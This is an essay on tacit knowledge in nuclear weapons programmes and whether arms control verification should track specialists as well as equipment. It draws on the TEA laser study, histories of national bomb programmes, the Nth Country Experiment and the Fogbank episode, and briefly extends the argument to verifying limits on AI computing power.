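# Weapons specialists' tacit knowledge as a reason for verifying people

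## The argument for verifying people as well as equipment

Inspectors who verify arms control agreements mostly check objects. They count missiles, put seals on equipment, and watch governments destroy what they have agreed to give up. They have much less to do with the specialists who made those objects. When a weapons plant closes, its designers, metallurgists and machinists keep what they learned there.

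One argument in nonproliferation policy is that verification should cover people as well as equipment. If a government can call its specialists back, destroying the plant only delays the programme, and an agreement that covers only equipment leaves out the specialists' knowledge, which was the hardest part of the programme to acquire. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) complained that governments watch the spread of nuclear materials but ignore the spread of the knowledge needed to make and use them. She wanted states to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who was going where to work or train.

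In this debate, reconstitution means rebuilding a programme after it has been dismantled. The cadre is the specialists who worked in the programme and whom a government can still call on. Personnel verification means checking on these people under an agreement. A government declares its specialists, and inspectors follow their employment and interview them.

### What a programme consists of, and what inspectors check

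A weapons programme needs material, equipment, documents, people, money and a political decision to go ahead. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a longer list for nuclear weapons, which he calls incomplete: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions able to manage a very large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse only as the whole network breaks down.

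Dismantlement removes some items on these lists much more effectively than others. Inspectors can ship out uranium and destroy centrifuges. They can confiscate documents, but they can't be sure they have found every copy. The next government may restore the money and political will. The specialists also remain, and no agreement can remove what they know, short of imprisoning them.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists techniques including declarations and exchanges of data, fact-finding missions, and "national technical means", the treaty phrase for a state's own satellites and other sensors. None of these techniques is limited to hardware. A government can declare its engineers as easily as its centrifuges, though it is much less obvious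 what an inspector could conclude from a list of engineers.

### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Explicit knowledge is recorded in documents, drawings, formulas or software, so others can copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and have not fully written down, or cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) starts from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell".

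Polanyi's stock examples are everyday ones, such as a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) applied the same point to trained professionals. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but recognising the disease in a patient takes practice under a teacher. Polanyi accepted that study can make some of this knowledge explicit. Researchers who analyse a skilled movement, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in it, which helps with training. But he thought such analysis always incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

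The best-known evidence that tacit knowledge matters in a laboratory comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. He interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser was a small project. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

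Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. One British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up when they could not find out why. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken in or sent out staff. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. Physicists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

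Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode was then too long. Its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Experience also showed that the electrodes did not need precise machining. One laboratory found it impossible to machine them to the fine tolerances it believed necessary, but another got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

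There are reasons to be careful with this study. Collins himself called the field "probably untypically suitable" for his thesis, since it was new and few of its tricks had yet entered anybody's training. Secrecy is a further complication. The laboratories saw one another as competitors, and a member of the Canadian group told him that a published article always shows you have done the thing but never enables others to do it. Some of what the readers lacked, then, was ordinary information that its owners had kept back. (In the 2021 interview Collins remembered the journals as containing very good information, which is kinder than his account at the time.)

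That complication points to an ambiguity in the idea of tacit knowledge. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges, which went out of balance at high speed and broke up. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance the rotor. She offers this as a case of missing tacit knowledge. But the remedy, wearing fabric gloves, can be written down once somebody has worked it out, whereas a trained eye for disease or Polanyi's sense of balance cannot. Both kinds of knowledge count as tacit under the usual definition, but they have different consequences for an inspector. A programme is tied to particular people only by know-how that cannot be written down. If the know-how merely happens to be unwritten, a government can have its specialists record it before they disperse, and a hidden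 file may then serve it nearly as well as the people.

### Four links, each of which can fail

The argument for personnel verification needs four things to be true:

1. The essential know-how is tacit.
2. It stays with the specialists after dismantlement.
3. Having those specialists makes rebuilding much faster.
4. Checks on people can reveal or deter the rebuilding.

Know-how that is tacit at one time may not stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a user today needs training only on the machine. Published work on lasers was also making more know-how explicit by 1974, when one unusually detailed article supplied scale drawings and even part numbers. An American laboratory that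 set out to follow the article still telephoned its authors first, and after the call it changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite. The argument also requires the tacit knowledge to be essential, and skill in making a component hardly matters if a state can buy the component.

The claim that know-how stays with the specialists may be wrong, because know-how may fade or spread. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie observes that people retire and die, and that skills decay without practice. The chapter discusses the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, meaning a loss of tacit knowledge so deep that a state would partly have to invent the weapon again. It is also uncertain whether individuals ever held the skill. Taber, reviewing a later book by Collins, reports Collins's view that a very significant form of tacit knowledge is collective and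 belongs to a society rather than to any one person. If something similar holds for a weapons laboratory, a scattered staff keeps less know-how than the sum of its members' memories would suggest. Know-how may instead spread. The British physicists who learned to build lasers could then teach others, and if weapons specialists do the same, any list of them will become out of date.

There is good reason to expect experienced specialists to build a weapon faster. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. But a weapons programme has many parts, and it can finish no sooner than the slowest one. Suppose a state needs five years to produce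 enough enriched uranium, and that designing the weapon in the meantime takes novices three years and veterans one. The state gets its bomb in year five either way. If it had hidden enough enriched uranium before the inspectors came, the veterans would bring the bomb forward from year three to year one. How much experienced specialists help a government therefore depends on what else survived of the programme, and nobody can determine that by studying the specialists alone.

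The claim that checks on people work has the least support. Many specialists do work with both permitted and prohibited uses, so knowing a metallurgist's employer may reveal little about what she does there. Governments may also watch the wrong movements. After 1991 the United States paid for civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists, fearing that they would sell their skills to rogue states. According to Carrigan, the mass exodus never happened, even though the re-employment schemes made slow progress, so it is hard to know how much they helped. (Dennis mentions one apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranians how to make fast detonators.) Carrigan also says that hardly anybody monitored who was entering Russia to learn, and that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

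A separate argument for verifying people depends on none of the first three links. A secret programme has to employ people, who see parts of its work and can inform on it or contradict one another in interviews. They are useful as witnesses whether or not their skills are rare, and a cleaner or a truck driver might be as useful as a physicist. Proposals for personnel verification often conflate this argument with the one about tacit knowledge, but the two lead to different lists of people to check.

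### How much the argument claims

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, what matters is expertise rather than hardware, and a state that has lost its plants but kept its specialists has lost little. Carrigan comes close to this when she writes that even if the world completely cut off the supply of nuclear materials, people with weapons knowledge could make more. In the weak version, expertise shortens the time a programme needs. Dennis holds this version and calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". He thinks a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

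The evidence so far favours Dennis. Because of the bare-handed technicians, Iran lost a number of centrifuges and, by Carrigan's own estimate, probably some weeks of work, but its engineers then solved the problem themselves. She also finds that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own people abroad to train, often under cover of a civilian energy programme, and brought them home. This shows how much training matters, but also that a determined state can train new specialists, which weakens the claim that the existing ones are irreplaceable. Even in Collins's most favourable case, the laser, Grimbledon (his name for a British defence laboratory) and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

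If the strong version is right, an agreement that ignores people is close to worthless, and governments would have reason to accept intrusive checks on scientists for as long as those scientists live. If only the weak version is right, a cadre saves a cheating state some months or years, and whether that matters depends on how long detection and response take. If inspectors need a year to notice a secret plant and governments need another year to respond, a cadre that cuts the rebuilding time from ten years to eight hardly changes the danger, but one that cuts it from three years to eighteen months lets the state finish before governments can respond.

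### Why the question has reached AI

The same reasoning now applies to proposals to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence. To trust such a limit, the parties would need to know that nobody has hidden data centres or large hidden collections of AI chips (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). One way to know is to count chips as they leave the factory, but the count would miss chips made at any factory the parties didn't know about.

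A fab is a factory that makes chips. It builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in a long sequence of steps, and each wafer holds many chips. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Nodes are named after sizes, such as 7 nanometres, but the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Newer nodes generally fit more circuitry into the same area. Yield is the share of a fab's chips that work. A fab that gets 30 working chips out of every 100 must process more than twice as many wafers as one that gets 70 to produce the same number of working chips, and it needs the machines, materials and electricity to do so.

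A secret fab would undermine a limit on computing power much as a secret enrichment plant undermines a ban on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could watch the known fabs and trace the machines that go into them. But if good yields depend on skills that can't be obtained from the machines or the written recipes, the engineers who have those skills are a limited resource too, and it is worth checking where they work. The value of checking depends on how long a group without such engineers would take to reach the same yields.

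## What nuclear weapons designers know that documents do not hold

The idea that weapons depend on tacit knowledge has been tested most thoroughly on nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They granted that much of the written knowledge is permanently public. As early as 1946, an American schoolteacher was reported to have worked out the size of a bomb from the US government's published history of the project. They asked whether someone with all the written knowledge could build a weapon.

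Between 1989 and 1991 they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design warheads. They had no security clearance and sought none, so they asked how designers work and avoided asking what any particular weapon contained. They also read the published histories of how each country got the bomb, to see whether documents alone had been enough.

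### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

The physics of the bomb was already well understood when Los Alamos opened in 1943. That April the theoretical physicist Robert Serber summarised it for the first recruits in five lectures, which contained the essential idea of the bomb. Some leading physicists thought the remaining work would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought anybody could see how to put a bomb together once the plutonium existed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in May 1942 that the theoretical problems needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only a little.

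Less than three years later Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from tasks that had looked trivial. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the military, but neither the army nor the navy made anything suitable. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were good at handling very small samples. Then in the spring of 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples they had measured. They had to give up their planned design for a plutonium bomb, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned.

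The replacement design required them to work on the flow of fluids, a branch of physics they knew less well. Their work on it was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, gave them simple, intuitive ways of thinking about the problem.

This history shows that the physics on paper was far from enough, but it is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. For example, nobody had measured the odd behaviour of reactor plutonium, but once somebody had, they could describe it in a report. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that Los Alamos may have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the histories suggest otherwise, but add that the historians who wrote them were not asking this question. Taylor's intuition is a better example of tacit knowledge, because his colleagues were among the best physicists in the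 world and could follow any equation he wrote down.

### Why computer codes did not replace judgement

Calculation ought to be the easiest part of weapons design to make explicit. During the war, women who were mostly wives of Los Alamos scientists did much of the arithmetic on hand-operated machines, one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. By the 1980s designers were running simulation programs, which they call codes, on some of the world's fastest computers. These codes were between 100,000 and a million lines long. By then some laboratory staff found the work dull. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) divides the history of the two laboratories into a "charismatic" period, a "routine" one and, since testing ended, a "virtual" one.

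The codes start from well-established physics, but a weapon involves so many interacting processes that nobody can solve all the equations. One designer said nobody could even write them all down. The programmer has to approximate, and it takes experience to know which approximations are safe. Another interviewee thought the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

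Designers filled the gap with nuclear tests. They predicted a device's yield (the energy its explosion would release), detonated the device, compared the result with the prediction and adjusted the code. They did not rely on a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, they counted a measured yield within 25 per cent of the prediction as "pretty good". Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served to check the physical models and were not tied to a particular weapon.

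A good match between a code's prediction and a test result didn't prove that the code was right. Designers couldn't put instruments inside the device where they most wanted them, so a test mainly gave a total for everything that happened in a very short time. Several different models could produce the same total, and one that fit the current test could be badly wrong for the next design. Sometimes a code predicted the yield correctly and the designers did not know why.

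A spy who copied such a code would get the equations and the adjustments, but not the designers' sense of when to distrust the output, or of how much it matters that a weapon has aged or that the factory made a part slightly differently. The designers called this judgement, and several described their work as more of an art than a science. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook and could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". This is the study's most direct evidence that some of the know-how cannot be written down, rather than that nobody has bothered to do so. But it is one man's failure, and another writer might have got further.

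New designers learned by working beside experienced ones. A recruit with a background in the right areas of physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put the late-1980s total nearer seventy. (Dennis gives fifty as the number at the height of the Cold War, lower than the interviewee's peak.) The ten-year figure applies to training a designer of highly refined weapons in an established laboratory. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, started with no trained designers and exploded its first bomb in about three years.

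The factories depended on judgement too. One weapons specialist wrote that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that someone else could make the same weapon, and that production workers learned to fill the gaps. For one manufacturing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, plant staff asked the designers whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers were answering 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

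The interviewees had a motive for stressing tacit knowledge. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a designer who insists that computer codes cannot replace tested judgement is also arguing for more tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes, denied the role of tacit knowledge.

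I find that a fair answer.

Nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated warheads, which are designed close to the point where a small change causes failure. One source told the two sociologists that much of the physics of larger and simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". A government that wanted only a crude bomb would need less of the designers' judgement, though nobody can say how much less.

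### What each programme had, and what it still had to learn

The spread of the bomb provides evidence about tacit knowledge that is independent of designers' own accounts. If documents were enough, a government with a good description of a working bomb and the material to fill it could simply build one. If tacit knowledge matters, its engineers would have to repeat much of the original work, and their bomb might differ from the original. According to Dennis, physicists in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, to build one. Governments that wanted a bomb could seldom hire someone with comparable experience.

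The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Programme | Start | First successful explosion | People with experience of an earlier design | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Manhattan Project) | 1942 | 1945 | None | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | None | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 had been at Los Alamos | Yes |
| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | A few | No |
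| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known in weapon design | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | None | No |

The Soviet Union had excellent documents on the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, was spying for Moscow. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet project, in October 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, was already developing his own bomb but decided it was safer to copy the American one first. He had strong nuclear physicists but nobody who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

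The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people for his laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His physicists were amateurs at production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, as his deputy. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

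Khariton was not a neutral witness, since in *The Khariton version* (1993) he and Smirnov were answering claims that Soviet intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, had produced the bomb. In a lecture covered in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they also stressed how much nuclear physics their colleagues had done before 1941. Other accounts give Fuchs more credit. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what he supplied as key information. The Nuclear Museum quotes a US congressional committee that thought he had done more damage than any other spy in history, but adds that historians still argue about this. Khariton's decision to copy suggests that the documents were valuable. They let his team concentrate on fewer approaches than the Americans had tried, although the team still had to learn how to carry them out.

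Britain could draw on more than twenty of its own scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind, but afterwards they compiled a working manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them from repeating most of the American work. Fuchs was especially useful here too, because his spying had made his memory outstanding and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers with him.

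The British took five years to build an atomic bomb, even with the help of Los Alamos veterans. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked in every part of the laboratory, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy". In 1944 planners had envisioned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons alone, and in the last of the five years they were still solving serious problems at the last minute.

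Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closest to a fair test of how much experience matters. When it opened in September 1952, it had access to the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos, some technical help, and bomb material from the national stock, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before. The core was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, around half of them young physicists who had just finished their doctorates. The laboratory's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that had held the device still standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

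Livermore's designers, however, had chosen to make something new rather than copy Los Alamos, so inexperience is only one possible reason for their failures. Overseas programmes, most of which had no experienced people, seem to have succeeded at their first tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against any strong claim that bomb-making skill stays where it began.

The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and gave China a reactor and plans for a uranium enrichment plant, but it shared very little about the weapon itself. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When the Soviet advisers withdrew in 1960, two designers left behind some shredded papers that the Chinese could still read. China tested a bomb in 1964, after about nine years' work.

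Pakistan may have had both a bomb design and the material to build it. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb tested in 1966, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master the most difficult part. Dennis, relying on news reports, adds that in 1982 China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, and thinks that the gift hardly sped up the programme. If the reports are right, this is the best evidence that a design and material together are not enough. But both accounts come from outside a secret programme, and nobody has shown how hard Pakistan was trying to finish quickly.

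Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had brought enrichment knowledge to Pakistan from his work at the European company URENCO, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya already owned advanced Western arms that its forces could not operate, and Dennis thinks it would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a bomb. That is plausible, but Libya appears never to have received the whole system, so his view remains a prediction.

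### Other reasons for the delays

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against attributing all of these years to missing tacit knowledge. Every programme except Livermore's had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while it designed the weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry. The Independent, in an article on Khariton, described a network that ran from uranium mines in Eastern Europe to processing plants in Siberia. A country can be slow to open mines and build reactors even if its bomb designers know exactly what they are doing.

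Secrecy also slowed programmes down. The British had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were on file at Los Alamos. These results were explicit knowledge, so copies would have been enough. The British also changed the design in 1950, because they wanted to finish assembling the bomb in flight and worried about an accident. That change caused some of their later problems, which the Americans would have had as well.

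Priority may have mattered more than either. Stalin gave his project whatever it needed, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and finished in five years, while the Soviet Union had none and finished in four. One comparison can't settle the matter, but this one doesn't support the idea that a few experienced people matter more than money and political backing.

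Despite these objections, the problems that engineers ran into remain evidence of tacit knowledge. Soviet and British engineers both had good descriptions of a working bomb, yet both groups spent years learning to make what was described. Industrial weakness explains why they lacked material, but it doesn't explain why people who knew what a component should look like had to invent the techniques for producing it. Some of those techniques were probably explicit knowledge that the Americans had kept secret, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

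MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge is important in designing nuclear weapons, and they compare it to friction, which slows work without stopping it. They add several qualifications. Later programmes knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which saved them from giving up or trying every approach at once. Their engineers could learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military work. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter most for the first bomb. A government might also avoid much of the work by settling for a crude weapon. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young American physicists with no weapons experience produced a design from public sources, although they never had to build it.

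Machines can also take over skills that people once needed. Iraq's experience before 1991 is a test of this, because the country bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies. It still had no bomb by the Gulf War, which MacKenzie and Spinardi largely blame on a shortage of skilled staff. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto a harder route.

These cases are also of limited use for personnel verification because they show how capable newcomers fared with somebody else's documents. A government rebuilding its own programme has its own records and can call back whole teams, and none of the countries in the table was in that position. The cases therefore give a rough idea of how long rebuilding takes without veterans, but little idea of how much time veterans would save. Even the rough idea is hard to apply in advance. Gordin, in *How Long Until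 Armageddon?*, recalls that American scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Carrigan suggests that, besides saving time, experience makes a secret programme easier to hide, because people who already know what works need fewer experiments and less spare material.

### Knowledge spread over many trades

The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that the knowledge is spread over many trades rather than held by a group as small as fifty designers, and that people in those trades must also know how to work together. The figure of fifty appeals to anyone who wants to verify people because inspectors could follow that many careers.

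Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence supports him. Even among designers, judgement was partly collective. Every design went through long review by colleagues before production, and one designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test. Designers also relied on machinists, production workers and materials specialists for skills they lacked themselves. Dennis makes a similar point about management. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project without being a physicist. He had built the Pentagon and knew how to get thousands of people in different places to finish one job.

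Inspectors who followed only the designers would therefore miss most of the people a government needs. If they tried to follow everybody, they would have thousands of people to track and would learn very little from most of them. A machinist who moves from a weapons plant to an aircraft factory has done nothing suspicious, nor has a chemist who joins a university. It would be more suspicious if a designer, two metallurgists, a production engineer and their old manager all joined the same new institute. To notice that, inspectors need to know who used to work with whom, which a list of names and qualifications does not record.

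Sims's objection fits Collins's view that much tacit knowledge is collective. On this view, a government that scatters its staff loses some of the skill at once, while one that moves whole teams into a civilian laboratory loses much less. Inspectors would have reason to worry more about the second government, even if both had declared the same number of specialists.

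## Rebuilding without the veterans: how know-how is lost, replaced and relearned

The value of a cadre of weapons specialists depends on how far other people would get without it. The United States has some experience of this. In the 1960s Livermore deliberately gave newcomers a bomb to design, and after the Cold War the country had to restart several kinds of production when most of the people who had done the work were gone.

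### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. Dobson and Pipkorn worked on the design half-time. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his army service, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the declassified records.

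None of the three knew much about bombs. Dobson had never taken a proper course in nuclear physics. Selden had written his thesis on liquid helium, and all he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. Both men described their earlier ignorance in the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) by James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who handled the group's technical questions.

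They had to send every question in writing. A committee of senior staff stood in for the support groups a real country would have and answered requests for calculations and experimental results. The managers insisted on paper because they feared that a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise would give something away. They evidently believed that a newcomer could tell from an expert's face whether he was on the right track.

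Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, after two and a half years, although they had spent only three person-years on the work. Late in 1965 they thought they were a month or two from finishing, and they later wrote that they would have submitted the design they had then if they had known how long the rest would take. They could have finished much sooner with a simpler uranium bomb, but they chose plutonium, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

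The three believed their design was credible without a test, but the reviewers were less confident. They recalculated it with computer codes that the three had not been allowed to use, got different numbers, and thought the predicted yield was too sensitive to small errors to rely on. But Frank later told Dobson and Selden that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

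So good physicists with no weapons experience could do, in three person-years, work that seems to require a rare specialist. The laboratories' estimate that it takes ten years to train a designer applied to refined warheads, and these men were designing a crude one. But when someone asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested they could not, because Livermore selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

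### Why a paper design is not a bomb

Under the experiment's rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made into any shape. They therefore skipped the work that the British had found hardest, even with help from Los Alamos veterans. Dobson and Selden's report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But machinists working from a drawing still have to learn how an unfamiliar metal behaves when they cut it, and the experiment did not measure how long that takes.

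Real parts may not fit as the drawing shows. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, mentions that the British used PVC tape to fill gaps in their first bomb. She also reports that the United States averaged six nuclear tests for each new model and that France needed up to 22 for a design. These weapons were more ambitious than the one the three physicists drew, so a crude bomb should need fewer tests.

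A would-be nuclear state would also have to make the plutonium. Livermore itself estimated that the plants for this would cost about $60 million, in the prices of the time, and need several hundred staff and around $10 million a year to run. It also assumed explosives plants and workshops, so three physicists would be a very small part of the workforce.

In other respects the experiment made the newcomers' job harder than it would be in a real programme. Two of them worked on it only half-time, and none of the three could discuss their ideas with other specialists, which Frank thought deprived them of vital feedback. The newcomers believed a team preparing a real test would find the work easier, because it could correct the design while building the device.

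If newcomers can replace designers more easily than production staff, inspectors who put designers first may be prioritizing the wrong people. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since it measured how long newcomers needed for design and did not cover production. It is still a reason to reject any proposal to track a few dozen physicists and ignore the workshops.

### Delay, and skills that a government can buy

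Dennis argues that missing tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but rarely stops it. If so, part of the reason is that people new to weapons work usually bring related technical skills. The Manhattan Project's physicists had never built a bomb, but many of them had built radios as boys. They could solder, diagnose a faulty vacuum tube and read one another's circuit diagrams. A country with decent universities and factories has many people with such basic skills, and they learn the rest through a period of trial and error.

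Dennis thinks it is very hard to stop a country that has time, money and a civilian nuclear programme and makes the bomb a priority, and he cites North Korea as an example. He still favours disrupting the growth of tacit knowledge, because the delay gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. His case therefore depends on governments using that time well.

A government may also be able to buy a machine that replaces the skill, as laboratories do when they buy a PCR machine to copy DNA. They don't need any connection to the method's inventor, Kary Mullis, or to anyone he trained. Dennis makes the same point about particle accelerators, which a company can now buy for industrial use without hiring one of Lawrence's students.

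When this happens, the manufacturer's engineers still need the skill, but the customer's technicians need much less of it. For an arms control inspector, this shifts importance from the buyer's old specialists to the seller's order book. The PCR example therefore supports controls on equipment, which complicates the argument that tacit knowledge is a reason to watch people instead.

It is doubtful how far this applies to nuclear weapons. A company can make money by automating DNA copying because thousands of laboratories want to do it, but very few organizations want to make bomb cores, and those that do keep their methods secret. General-purpose machine tools and simulation software have surely replaced some of the skill needed in the 1940s, but buyers must still learn to use them on materials they were not designed for.

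### Fogbank

The W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarine missiles, contains a secret material called Fogbank. In 2000 the United States decided to make Fogbank again to prolong the warhead's life, but the production line had closed and most of the people who had made the original had retired or were otherwise unavailable. Engineers reconstructed the process from old records and built a new plant, according to a Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

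According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the engineers arrived at a tentative reconstructed process in March 2007, but the final tests revealed problems with the material. That September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories and plants, made Fogbank an emergency priority. That effort also failed, and finding a method that worked took about another year.

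Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the extra cost at $69 million, about 3 per cent of the roughly $2.1 billion that NNSA estimated it had spent on prolonging the lives of its warheads from 2003 to 2008. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year later than planned.

Public evidence for the cause of the failure is thin. Historic Mysteries, a popular website, says that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity that the original Fogbank had needed. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in its note on the Los Alamos article, also points to an impurity. The original makers seem not to have known that the impurity mattered.

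If so, the new team could not have got the answer by asking a veteran, because the old process had worked thanks to an accidental feature that nobody had identified. A veteran might still have noticed that the team was cleaning the ingredients differently, which could have saved months. Once chemists identified the feature, they could write it down and control the quality better than the original makers had.

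The delay had other causes besides lost skill. GAO found that NNSA had recognised early that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, so it planned to build the new plant in good time, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed about safety rules, and the programme manager had no authority over construction. NNSA also failed to use the pilot plant as planned, so it missed the chance to find problems early.

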